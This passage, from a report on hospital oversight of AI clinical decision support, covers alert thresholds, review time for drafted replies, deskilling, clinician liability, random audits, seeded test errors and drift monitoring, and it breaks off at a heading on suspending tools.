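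Making alerts harder to refuse would therefore be a crude remedy. If clinicians had followed all 1,000 red alerts, they would have acted on 918 sound pieces of advice and 42 that were at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Patients might well have been better off on average, but nothing would have protected them from the 42. The hospital needs clinicians to tell good alerts from bad ones, and a compulsory click doesn't show that they even read the alert.

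Part of the problem may be that too many alerts were red. In the 2025 study, 35–45% of visits in the AI group began with a red answer, so a clinician seeing 30 patients in a shift would get at least one red alert for about 10 to 14 of them. Only about 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure. Some red alerts concern harms that a 14-day follow-up would miss, such as unnecessary antibiotics, but it is hard to believe that so many visits contained a problem worth stopping for. The panel's 91.8% doesn't show that the interruptions were justified, because advice can be safe and appropriate without being worth an interruption.

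### Choosing a threshold

A hospital can decide which alerts should interrupt by considering the severity of the harm, the positive predictive value and the number of alerts per shift.

1. List the problems that the software can detect and sort them by how much harm would follow if nobody acted. Consider whether a pharmacist or nurse would notice in time.
2. Run the software silently, as Penda's shadow mode does, and have clinicians grade a random sample of each type of alert. Count an alert as true only if the problem was real, worth stopping for and not already in hand.
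3. Set a minimum positive predictive value for each level of harm, using the formula below.
4. Count how many pop-ups a clinician would get per shift, and remove the least valuable types until the number is below a limit set in advance.
5. Write the result into the prompt or rules, then repeat the silent run to check that the software follows them.

An interruption is worthwhile on average if the benefit of the true alerts outweighs the cost of the false ones. If *B* is the benefit of a true alert and *C* is the cost of a false one, then:

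minimum positive predictive value = *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

Suppose a clinic considers one true alert about a serious harm to be worth nine false interruptions. The minimum positive predictive value is then 1 ÷ (9 + 1), or 10%, assuming clinicians act on every true alert. If they act on only half, *B* falls from 9 to 4.5 and the minimum rises to about 18%. The clinic has to measure the alert's actual positive predictive value in its own patients because, as with sepsis alerts, it depends on how common the problem is.

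In this invented example, each clinician at a clinic sees 30 patients per shift. Dealing with a pop-up takes about a minute, and the clinic limits pop-ups to six per shift.

| Possible alert | Harm if missed | Minimum predictive value | Measured predictive value | Alerts per shift | Display |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug the patient is allergic to | Serious | 10% | 40% | 0.2 | Pop-up |
| Dose too high for the patient's kidneys | Serious | 10% | 50% | 0.5 | Pop-up |
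| Dangerous vital sign with no plan | Serious | 10% | 30% | 1.0 | Pop-up |
| Possible rare disease | Serious | 10% | 4% | 3.0 | Bell |
| Unnecessary antibiotic | Moderate | 50% | 60% | 4.0 | Pop-up |
| Missing detail in the history | Minor | 67% | 70% | 9.0 | Bell |

The four types of pop-up total 5.7 per shift, and about three of those are true. The rare disease alert fails because 24 out of 25 are false, even though the harm it warns of would be serious. The missing history alert passes on predictive value, but it would raise the total to 14.7 per shift.

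Adding it would also make the system look more accurate, raising the share of pop-ups that were true from 53% to 63%, because most would now be correct warnings about minor omissions. A hospital should therefore report predictive value separately for each level of harm. If the association that Ancker and colleagues found also held here, the extra pop-ups would make clinicians about 10% less likely to accept any given pop-up, including the one about the allergy.

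*Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* notes that the optimal volume of alerts is unknown, so the clinic should treat its limit of six as a starting point and see how clinicians respond. The measured predictive values are also rough for rare alerts. A silent run of 100 shifts would produce only about 20 allergy alerts, and if eight were true, the real predictive value could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 61%. Even the low end is well above the 10% minimum, so the clinic can go ahead.

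Reviewers should also read a random sample of visits marked with a bell or a green check mark and count the serious problems the threshold missed. If they find several, the definition of red is too narrow, even if clinicians respond well to the pop-ups they get.

A pop-up shouldn't appear again for the same clinician and patient unless something relevant has changed, such as the dose or a test result. Muting all alerts for a fixed time is riskier, since it made one sepsis model less accurate. If a serious problem remains after the clinician dismisses the pop-up, the software can alert a pharmacist, who may know something the clinician doesn't. For a very few errors, such as a tenfold overdose for an infant, the hospital can block the order until a second person agrees. Poly and colleagues note that such hard stops may reduce inappropriate overrides but need careful use, because a wrong one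 can delay needed treatment.

A threshold written into a prompt can change when the model changes, even if nobody edits the prompt. Penda designed AI Consult to make switching models easy, but a new model may apply "safety-critical" to more cases and double the number of red alerts. Tests before any switch should also compare the number of pop-ups per shift and the share that are correct.

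## Giving reviewers time, skill and authority to disagree

Even with well-chosen alerts and clear screens, a clinician still has to check the advice, and needs enough time to do so, enough skill to recognize an error and the authority to refuse the advice. Time is a problem because saving it is one of the main reasons to buy the software.

### How long drafted replies take

The best time measurements come from drafted replies to patients, because record systems log when a clinician opens a message, starts a reply and sends it. At the New York health system where staff used 19.4% of drafts, replies that began from a draft took a median of 331 seconds and replies written from scratch took 355, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. Staff chose when to use drafts and may have used them for easier messages, so the drafts may not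 explain the whole difference.

Even if they do, the saving across an inbox is small. For 200 replies, staff would use about 39 drafts and save roughly 16 minutes. They would lose that time if they spent six seconds looking at each of the other 161 drafts.

Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues timed 919 replies by 100 physicians at a Dutch hospital (*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, 2025). Physicians who kept at least a tenth of the draft's wording took a median of 153 seconds per reply, and those who started from a blank page took 157. The first group wrote faster (74 seconds against 88) but took longer to start writing (53 seconds against 34). Those 53 seconds included reading the patient's message, reading the draft and any look at the chart. Physicians who started with a draft but discarded nearly all of it spent 100 seconds writing, so rejecting a draft took extra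 time even though nothing on the screen discouraged it.

*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier trial in San Diego. Reading time rose by 21.8% with drafts, replies became 17.9% longer and writing time didn't clearly change. In the group that got drafts first, median reading time rose from 26 seconds to 31. Those extra five seconds are enough to read about 20 words, but the drafts reprinted in the study are 100 words or longer. Some physicians presumably ignored the drafts, and others may have read them while editing, but few can have read a whole draft before deciding to use it.

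Drafts can still make the work feel easier. *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a review from November 2026, describes a pilot in which clinicians reported less exhaustion although their logged time didn't change. In another pilot, support staff saved 23 seconds per message and clinicians saved three. Reducing exhaustion is worthwhile, but it doesn't free up time for extra appointments.

### What clinicians would have to edit

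In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) estimated how much work a better draft could save. They compared drafts sentence by sentence with replies clinicians had written to the same messages, and counted what a clinician would have to add or delete. A clinician would have kept about 20% of a draft from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best general model they tested, and the draft would have covered 43% of the reply the clinician wanted. They combine these figures into an estimated 26% reduction in editing, but they did not time any editing, so the estimate reflects overlap in text and may not match the time saved.

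Using a different clinician's reply as the draft would have reduced editing by only 24%. Much of the editing therefore reflects differences between clinicians, so a hospital shouldn't count every edit as a corrected error.

But without special instructions, the smaller models in the study asked about symptoms in 2% of their drafts, while clinicians did so in 36% of their replies, which is a clinically important difference. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and complained of constant nausea. The draft suggested she might need to adjust her diet. The physician deleted this and asked whether she could be pregnant. To make that edit, the physician had to think about the patient's problem independently, which takes longer than correcting a sentence.

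Tim Burdick, a family doctor on the Dartmouth team, guesses that drafts will bring a substantial benefit once physicians edit less than 30% of the content. This would be a risky target for managers, because physicians who stop reading the drafts also edit less.

### Two hundred outputs a day

Suppose a clinic's software produces 200 outputs a day, and the clinic gives a clinician two hours to review them. A minute may be enough to check a reply about a normal cholesterol result, but a drug change could easily need three.

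| | One minute each | Three minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed for all 200 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 10 hours |
| Outputs reviewed in two hours | 120 | 40 |
| Outputs left over each day | 80 | 160 |

If the clinic expects all 200 in two hours anyway, each gets 36 seconds. The real patient messages in one of the Dartmouth test sets averaged 69 words, and a typical Dutch draft had about 50. Reading both at 240 words a minute takes 30 seconds, which leaves six seconds to open the chart, find the kidney test and decide.

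Demand is also rising. Patients' messages to US clinicians increased by 153% between 2020 and 2025, while office visits increased by 17%, according to AJMC (2026). *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) describes a hypothetical clinic that buys an accurate system, has its doctors check the output instead of assessing patients fully, and then gives each doctor more patients because checking is quick. The doctors end up accepting whatever the system suggests. The arithmetic above shows that a real clinic's schedule could easily lead to the same result.

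The clinic could start by producing fewer drafts. If 80% of the messages never got a reply, as in New York, only 40 of the 200 drafts would be useful. Reviewing those at three minutes each would fit exactly into the two hours. Someone would still have to decide which messages need no reply, and a mistake could leave a sick patient without an answer.

The clinic can also send drug questions to a pharmacist, schedule more time, or switch off drafting once the day's review time is used up. Switching off drafting may add little time, since the Dutch physicians took about as long with a draft as without one. Doctors who have to write the reply themselves also have to form a view of the problem.

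### Does working with AI weaken the skill to check it?

More time helps only if the reviewer can recognize an error, and clinicians who rely on a model for years might gradually lose that ability. The best-known evidence of this loss, often called deskilling, comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors called endoscopists look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An endoscopist's adenoma detection rate is the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

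Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that in late 2021 introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen. The centers then used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

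This was an observational study, and the two groups of patients differed. The later group was slightly younger, which lowers the expected rate, and included more men, which raises it. The fall remained after adjustment for age and sex, but other differences between the groups may have contributed to it. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study didn't report how long endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect what they find. It is also unclear whether the later patients who went without AI were a random selection.

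*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that neither adenomas per colonoscopy nor advanced adenomas per colonoscopy fell significantly, and argues that this is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The objection is only partly convincing. Adenomas per colonoscopy fell 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43, which is about the same relative drop as in the detection rate, so the study may have been too small to confirm it. Advanced adenomas didn't fall at all, which is more reassuring.

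Three months is also a short time in which to lose a skill built up over decades, so the endoscopists may instead have looked less carefully on days without the software. Rogelberg (2025) reports that Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, speculated that overreliance was partly to blame. Patients would be worse off either way, but a lapse of attention should be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

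A longer Japanese study found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed one center, which had detection software in half of its examination rooms, from 2021 to 2023 and analyzed 4,712 matched patients. In the rooms without the software, endoscopists who had been good at finding adenomas before it was introduced kept a higher detection rate, and the weaker ones showed no significant change. This study was also observational, and the center may have been unusual. Together, the two studies suggest that deskilling in colonoscopy is possible but far from established.

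Evidence about language models is thinner still. In Sánchez's October 2026 review, the Polish study is the only main one on whether clinicians keep their unaided skill. Spotting a growth on a screen is very different from noticing that a treatment plan leaves out heart failure, so a hospital can't use the colonoscopy figures to predict what language models will do to its clinicians' skills. A plausible but untested concern is that trainees are at greater risk than experienced doctors, because a resident who has only ever edited drafts may never learn to write a plan alone.

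### Training and practice without the model

The 20-hour course in Pakistan did not make physicians reliable reviewers, so a hospital shouldn't rely on training to make its reviewers catch many more errors. Training can still teach reviewers things they couldn't guess, for example that the software doesn't read scanned letters or that its drafts rarely ask questions. An hour spent on errors found in the hospital's own test is probably more useful than a general course on AI.

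The Decoder reports that experts who responded to the colonoscopy study called for performance monitoring and regular practice without AI to preserve skill. Practice alone may not be enough. After the software arrived, the Polish endoscopists in the study still did 648 of their 1,382 colonoscopies (47%) without it. If their skill did decline, it declined despite a great deal of unaided work, so clinicians may also need feedback on what they missed.

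Withholding an effective tool to keep doctors in practice could also harm the patients they see that day. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomized trials in which endoscopists found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with the software and 36.7% without it. Practicing on past cases avoids this risk. Each of 20 clinicians could work through 15 old charts a year without the model, then see what a safe plan had to include. If the hospital ran the first round before launch, these 300 decisions a year would give it roughly an 80% chance of detecting a fall in correct plans from 80% to 70% from one year to the next.

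### Why agreeing is easier

A skilled reviewer with enough time may still accept advice they doubt if rejecting it brings extra work or legal risk. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., *BMJ* analysis, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid lump on ultrasound to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If the doctor accepts the tool's assessment, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If the doctor overrides it, they have to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing the biopsy, and they may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the tool turns out to be right.

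Even without the legal risk, the extra work of refusing adds up. If refusing a recommendation takes two minutes longer than accepting it, a doctor who refuses 10 a day spends an extra 20 minutes. A doctor who is already late can avoid this by agreeing in doubtful cases, and the hospital's records will then show a very high rate of agreement with the model.

Written reasons help the next clinician understand why the patient isn't taking a drug and help the hospital find faults in the model. But a hospital can let clinicians refuse advice with one click and later ask them for reasons in a sample of cases. For dangerous decisions, it can ask for a reason whether clinicians accept or refuse the advice, because starting a blood thinner deserves at least as much explanation as declining to start one.

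### How potential jurors judge the doctor

Experiments with members of the public suggest that doctors have some reason to fear blame. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 US adults a story in which an AI system recommended a treatment, a doctor accepted or rejected it, and the patient was harmed. When the system had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more leniently for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended unusual care, they did not judge the doctor more leniently for rejecting the advice and giving standard care.

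In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked participants to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Participants were more likely to side with the patient if an AI system had flagged the abnormality than if it had missed it too. They were more forgiving of the radiologist when they were also told that the system often raised false alarms. A hospital that has measured its AI system's false alarm rate may therefore give its doctors some legal protection.

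Participants in both experiments read short descriptions by themselves. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and lawyers for both sides and then argue with each other, so the size of these effects in court is unknown. Neither experiment involved free-text advice from a language model. Still, doctors respond to the risk they perceive, and a record that they rejected a warning looks bad afterward.

### Does clinician review shift the blame to doctors?

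Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that review by clinicians moves responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. They say regulators in the US and EU and the World Health Organization recommend that clinicians review and approve AI output. This safeguard would work only if doctors who are already short of time and attention could care for patients and also reliably catch errors made by software whose workings they can't see. The policy still makes doctors the final guarantors of the software's safety, and developers can release products sooner because a doctor will be checking.

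Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues say in a *Lancet* article that human oversight often becomes symbolic under time pressure, according to a summary in HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026). Medical Protection, which defends clinicians against legal claims, warns in a 2025 article on dentistry that treating human review as the ultimate safeguard overestimates human reliability. Giorgetti and colleagues borrow the term "liability sponge" for a person who absorbs the blame for a machine's mistakes. They add that a doctor may also take the blame for a workflow the hospital designed.

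The experiments on missed errors support the factual part of this argument. Doctors overlooked two-thirds of the flawed drafts in a simulated inbox, so their review is a poor guarantee that errors will be caught. It is less certain how far legal responsibility has moved, because Giorgetti and colleagues find it unclear how liability should be divided among doctors, hospitals and developers.

The main reply is that the treating clinician may know things about the patient that no developer or hospital committee can, and is there to refuse the software's advice. The physician who asked about pregnancy added a question that the software had left out. Clinicians can also make sure that a plan fits the patient's wishes, which Giorgetti and colleagues say AI systems often overlook. Removing doctors' responsibility altogether would also give them one less reason to check the advice carefully.

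This reply is strong when the doctor knows the patient. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) describes the clinician as someone who "presumably knows the patient", but often the clinician doesn't. A doctor covering a colleague's inbox may never have met the patient and may have little to go on except the chart the model has already read. Knowing the patient also doesn't help with faults a doctor can't see, such as a model update that changed how the software handles kidney tests.

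### A workable division of duties

It makes sense to assign each duty to whoever can best prevent the error. Clinicians can't create most of the conditions for real review on their own. The hospital controls the schedule and the rules for refusing advice. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* also lists knowledge of the system as a condition, and most of that knowledge has to come from the developer.

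| | Responsible for | Has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Faults in the product and limits it didn't disclose | Test results, a list of what the software didn't read, notice of model changes, and fixes for reported errors |
| Hospital | The choice of uses and the conditions for review | Local testing, scheduled review time, an easy way to refuse, and someone with the power to switch the tool off |
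| Clinician | Judgment about the particular patient | A check against the patient and the evidence on the screen, a refusal when the advice looks wrong, and a report when there is too little time |

In the brain bleed case, the developer would be responsible if the software hid the fact that it hadn't read the scanned letter. If the screen listed the letter as unread but the schedule gave the doctor 36 seconds, most of the responsibility would be the hospital's. If the doctor had several minutes, saw the unread letter on the list and ordered the blood thinner without opening it, the mistake would be the doctor's.

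This division is a proposal and doesn't describe current law. A hospital can write the developer's duties into its contract and promise staff that it won't discipline them for a reasonable refusal that turns out to be wrong. It can't stop a patient from suing the doctor, but it can record how many outputs each doctor had to review each day and how much time the schedule allowed, so that a court can consider the working conditions along with the doctor's decision.

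## Monitoring whether review still works

Clinicians may review advice carefully in the first month and barely look at it a year later. The inbox grows and the vendor replaces the model. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality and safety, also warns that reviewers who rarely find an error stop expecting one. A hospital therefore has to keep measuring how often the model is wrong and how often reviewers notice.

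### What to record for each output

The software should save a record of the advice when the clinician sees it, because a language model may give a different answer if someone asks again later.

| What to record | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of the model and prompt | Whether errors began after a change | Why the change caused them |
| Patient data the model read | Whether it missed a document or used an old result | What the clinician learned from the patient |
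| The advice, exactly as displayed | What the clinician had to check | Whether it was right |
| Sources displayed, and any the clinician opened | Whether the evidence was within reach | Whether the clinician read it properly |
| The clinician's action and the final text or order | What changed | Why it changed, or whether the change was correct |
| Time from display to decision | Reviews too short for a real check | Whether a long review was a careful one |
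| What later happened to the patient | Serious harm, including harm that appears late | Whether the advice caused it |

A low rate of edits does not necessarily mean that AI drafts are accurate. NYU Langone Health in New York tried AI-written summaries of hospital stays on 100 general medicine admissions, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. Residents edited a smaller share of the AI summaries than of those written by physicians, but senior doctors found more errors in the AI drafts.

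*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* points out that automated scores of similarity between the draft and final text don't show what changed, so they don't solve this. Correcting a dose from 50 mg to 5 mg deletes one character, while adding a friendly greeting changes much more text.

Review times are most informative when they are very short. Nobody can read a 100-word draft in four seconds, but a draft may stay open for three minutes only because the doctor took a phone call.

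Outcomes can be misleading because treatment changes them. If a nurse acts on a correct warning and the patient recovers, the log will contain a warning with no emergency after it, just as it would after a false alarm.

### Why a high acceptance rate is ambiguous

The easiest figure to get from the log is the acceptance rate, the share of outputs that clinicians leave unchanged. Suppose they accept 99% of outputs, and 5% of all outputs are wrong. Out of 1,000 outputs, 50 are wrong and clinicians change 10. Even if every change corrects an error, they catch only 20% of the errors. They may catch none, since all 10 changes could be to advice that was already right.

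maximum catch rate = share of outputs changed ÷ share of outputs that are wrong (up to 100%)

The same 99% acceptance rate therefore has very different meanings for different models.

| Model's error rate | Maximum catch rate | Minimum number of errors that get through per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100% | 0 |
| 1% | 100% | 0 |
| 2% | 50% | 10 |
| 5% | 20% | 40 |
| 10% | 10% | 90 |

Accepting almost every output does little harm when the model is nearly perfect. At an error rate of 0.1%, even reviewers who read nothing would let through only one error in 1,000 outputs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about software engineering, argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't reviewing it. Frequent edits don't prove that clinicians are checking the content, though, because those who change 30% of drafts may only be adjusting the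 tone.

### Auditing a random sample

The hospital has to measure the model's error rate without relying on reviewers' decisions. Each month, someone draws a random sample from all the model's outputs, including those that clinicians accepted. Two other clinicians grade the model's original advice against the chart as it stood at the time, using the definitions of dangerous answers from local testing. They don't know what the reviewer decided until they have finished grading.

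If auditors find 20 wrong outputs in a sample of 400, the error rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.3% to 7.6%. If the reviewers had corrected four of those 20, their catch rate would be 20%, with a 95% interval of 8% to 42%. An audit of this size measures the model's error rate fairly well but the reviewers' catch rate poorly, and it already takes each auditor 33 hours at five minutes per output.

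Asking clinicians to rate the outputs they use takes less effort but gives weaker evidence, because they may overlook the same errors they missed the first time. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes the pilot in which 94.7% of notes were free of serious errors. Thirty-one physicians used the software for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024, and physicians rated 356 of the notes (4.7%). They scored each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could cause if uncorrected, a sensible scale for any audit. According to Medical Economics, the errors included an instruction to start aspirin that nobody had prescribed and a wrong dose of the diabetes drug metformin.

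### What airports learned from planting threats

A hospital can measure the catch rate more efficiently by seeding errors, because it already knows which outputs are wrong. Airports have used a similar method for more than two decades. In 2000, Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing threat image projection. The software adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag and records whether the security screener notices it. A screener who presses the button for a suspected threat learns at once whether it was a test. Real threats are so rare that screeners would otherwise get almost no feedback.

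*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analyzed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport from 2015 to 2019. The software added a threat to 2.9% of bags. The researchers also had results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who spotted more of the projected threats were also more likely to find the real items.

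The projected threats also made performance look better than it was. Screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests, but a larger share of the projected threats. An earlier study at another airport had found that about a third of projected images looked unrealistic, which may make them easier to spot. Detection of projected threats also rose over the four years. The screeners may have improved, or they may have come to recognize the images, although the airport replaced at least 10% of them every year. If a hospital reuses the same 40 errors, its catch rate will probably rise as reviewers come to recognize them.

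Planted targets may improve detection as well as measure it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students search displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays, and people tend to miss rare targets. The students missed fewer of these Ts when the researchers added displays with known targets and gave feedback on those. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often the added displays contained the matching kind. This suggests that planting only wrong doses might not help clinicians notice omissions, though finding a letter is very different from judging a treatment plan.

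### Seeding errors without risk to patients

Airport software can safely add a fake gun to the X-ray image of a real bag because the screener can look at the bag again. Adding a false dose to the advice about a real patient would be much more dangerous, since the clinician might act on it before anyone could step in. A hospital can avoid this risk by using separate test cases.

1. Build each case from an invented patient or an old, anonymized chart. Never alter the advice about someone who is receiving care.
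2. Use errors that the product has really made, including omissions. Add test cases with sound advice too, so that reviewers can't assume every unfamiliar patient is a trap and the hospital can see how often they reject right advice.
3. Put the cases in the ordinary queue, but have the software block every message, order and prescription that comes from them. Check the block before each round.
4. Tell the reviewer immediately after the decision that the case was a test, and show them the error.
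5. Have someone outside the clinical team keep the list of cases, remove any that are still open at the end of the day, and stop the round when the clinic is short of staff.

For example, a test case might reuse the draft that called a dangerous potassium result "a little high." If the doctor clicks "send," the system blocks the message and shows them what they missed.

Live seeding works best for shared inboxes and central pharmacy review, where staff often deal with patients they have never met. A family doctor may notice an unfamiliar name, which would inflate the catch rate. Emergency departments and intensive care shouldn't use live seeding, because even a few minutes spent on an invented patient could delay care for a real one. They can use the same cases in a separate session, as in the test of adoption and resistance rates.

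Suppose a clinic's reviewers catch 30 of 40 seeded errors in a month. The catch rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 60% to 86%. The clinic can combine this with the error rate from its audit:

share of outputs that are wrong after review = error rate × (1 − catch rate)

With an error rate of 5%, about 12 or 13 of every 1,000 outputs are still wrong after review. The interval for the catch rate gives a range of 7 to 20. The interval accounts only for chance, so more wrong outputs will get through than estimated if seeded errors are easier to spot than real ones. Narrowing it to about five percentage points either side would take roughly 290 seeded errors.

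Forty errors are far too few to judge individual clinicians. Buser and colleagues found that separating stronger from weaker screeners with a reliability of 0.7, where 1 is perfect, took about 100 tests per person. That reliability is enough for comparing groups, but for decisions that affect a person's job they recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 tests on average. A clinician who reviews 40 outputs a day and sees one seeded error per 100 would need about a year to reach 100 tests and more than two years to reach 214.

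### Consent, trust and changed behavior

Before the program starts, the hospital should tell staff that some cases will be tests, roughly how many to expect and who will see the results. It shouldn't tell them which cases are tests. If the hospital intends to publish the findings, its research ethics committee should decide whether the program needs formal consent. Patients should not be able to recognize themselves in a test case.

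Some clinicians will object that their employer is trying to trick them. They have a point, especially if the hospital gives them 36 seconds per output and then records what they miss. A hospital should give clinicians enough time to review outputs before it tests them. It should also keep individual results away from managers. Some airports reward or penalize screeners for their scores, but a clinician with a bonus at stake could reject everything doubtful, and patients would lose good advice.

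Reviewers will also be more careful because they know about the tests, so a hospital that seeds errors for only one month a year will measure an unusually careful month. If it seeds a few errors all year round, the extra care becomes part of ordinary work and the result reflects the review patients actually get. The tests could still create false confidence. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system shows that it contains no projected threat, and doctors might similarly come to rely on the software to block their mistakes.

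Live seeding in hospitals is promising but still has little direct evidence behind it. *From Human Oversight to Human-in-the-Loop* (Sharma, Sharma and Sharma, 2026) found that measures of how well human oversight works are still immature.

### Detecting drift

An unchanged tool can still become less accurate as patients and medical practice change. A clinic may start treating more children, or a new guideline may make last year's advice wrong. Vendors also update their models. In Scientific American, the oncologist Ravi Parikh says that several medical algorithms, including one at Penn Medicine, performed worse during the pandemic, and that many institutions don't routinely monitor their products.

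Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that hospitals should test separately for changes in the data and for worse performance, because a new group of patients may change the data without being harder for the model to advise on. For a language model under review, a hospital can learn more by comparing results from a fixed set of test cases, the monthly audit and the seeded errors.

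| Fixed test cases | Audit of new outputs | Seeded errors | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| More errors | More errors | No change | The model, its prompt or its access to the chart has changed |
| No change | More errors | No change | Patients, documentation or medical practice have changed |
| No change | No change | Reviewers catch fewer | Review has weakened |

A control chart helps separate a real change from chance variation. Suppose the auditors grade 200 outputs a month and normally find 5% wrong. The expected count is 10, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 3.1. Charts usually set the upper limit three standard deviations above the average, which is 19.2 here, so 20 or more wrong outputs in a month would be a signal of a real change.

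If nothing has changed, chance alone will produce such a month about once in 30 years. If the error rate doubles to 10%, the chart has a 53% chance of detecting the change in any one month and a 90% chance within three. A second limit at two standard deviations, or 17 wrong outputs, gives earlier warning but also a false alarm every three or four years. Three months is much too long to wait when an error could kill someone, so a single dangerous error also needs a response.

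The hospital can chart acceptance and review time in the same way. If acceptance jumps after a model update, the advice may have improved or may only have become more persuasive. The next audit and seeded errors can help the hospital tell which.

### What incident reports miss

An incident report can show how an error happened, which no chart can do. But staff report only some incidents, because someone has to notice the error, connect it with the software, know where to report it and find the time. If staff notice half of the harmful errors, connect half of those with the software and report one in five of those, the hospital learns of 5% of them. Three reports a month would then mean about 60 harmful errors a month.

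Reports can also rise because staff have become better at reporting. Ibrahim and colleagues examined 1,339 reports in a public database of AI incidents and found that the number involving overreliance had risen as AI use spread, but their share of all reports had stayed fairly steady. A hospital should therefore be wary of treating a month with few reports as a safe one. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) says user complaints and sentinel events (serious, unexpected harm to patients) are unlikely to be enough on their own.

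A report button beside the advice would help, especially if it attaches the log entry automatically. Staff should also use it for near misses, where someone caught a dangerous error in time. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends tracking near misses, how often reviewers escalate a problem, and whether they were able to change the outcome. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) suggests examining such signals at weekly or monthly meetings, with extra meetings after an incident, a software update or a sudden change in performance. Several overrides of advice about the same drug in one week may reveal a fault before anyone reports it.

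### What health systems do now

Stanford Health Care has published an unusually detailed account of its monitoring, *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025). Its framework covers whether the software runs properly, whether its output is accurate and whether it benefits anyone. Each tool's plan specifies what to measure, when to review the results, who must act if they change and what that person should do.

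Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) report in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* on the use of ChatEHR, Stanford's tool for asking language models about a patient's record. Stanford made it available to about 7,000 clinicians in September 2025. Over the next three months, 1,075 trained users held about 23,000 sessions. Only about 5% of users rated any answers, and two-thirds of their ratings were positive.

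Stanford also checked a 10% sample of conversations, which included 719 summaries. The average summary contained 2.33 unsupported statements, of which 0.73 had no basis in the patient's record and 1.60 contradicted it. Half of the summaries contained at least two such statements, but 72.6% of the ratings for summaries of a patient's history were positive. The figures don't show whether users missed the errors or considered them trivial. The method also checks only what a summary includes, so it can't detect omissions, such as a brain bleed that the summary leaves out.

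Stanford checks seven automated tasks, such as finding patients who may need hospice care, by rerunning a set of test cases whenever a model changes. It also periodically re-extracts some of the test patients' records to check whether the software still retrieves the same data. Clinicians gave positive feedback on 81% of the hospice suggestions, but only 20% of the patients they confirmed were referred to inpatient hospice care. Some tasks have no accuracy figure because Stanford launched them before it was collecting feedback consistently.

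The language model behind ChatEHR costs about $1,500 a month, or 16 cents per query. Human auditors are likely to cost more. At the $120 an hour that Shah and colleagues assume for a physician's time, one auditor grading 200 outputs a month would cost about $2,000. Shah asked in Scientific American whether AI would be viable if it raised the cost of care by 20%.

Other health systems are building similar programs. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) medical center is developing a platform called IMPACC to monitor its AI tools automatically. Radiology accounts for about 76% of the AI devices the FDA has authorized. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) found that many radiology tools still have limited monitoring. Clinicians then have to work out for themselves which outputs are reliable.

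Such programs are still the exception. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* drew on interviews with people who work with medical AI and found that most institutions monitored it ad hoc. One informatics chief recalled that about five years earlier nobody had monitored anything, so the center started with yearly checks. The AMIA conference session *Scaling AI Monitoring in Clinical Care* also states that few health systems have robust continuous monitoring. Makers don't appear to fill the gap. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for surveillance after launch.

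### When to restrict or suspend a tool

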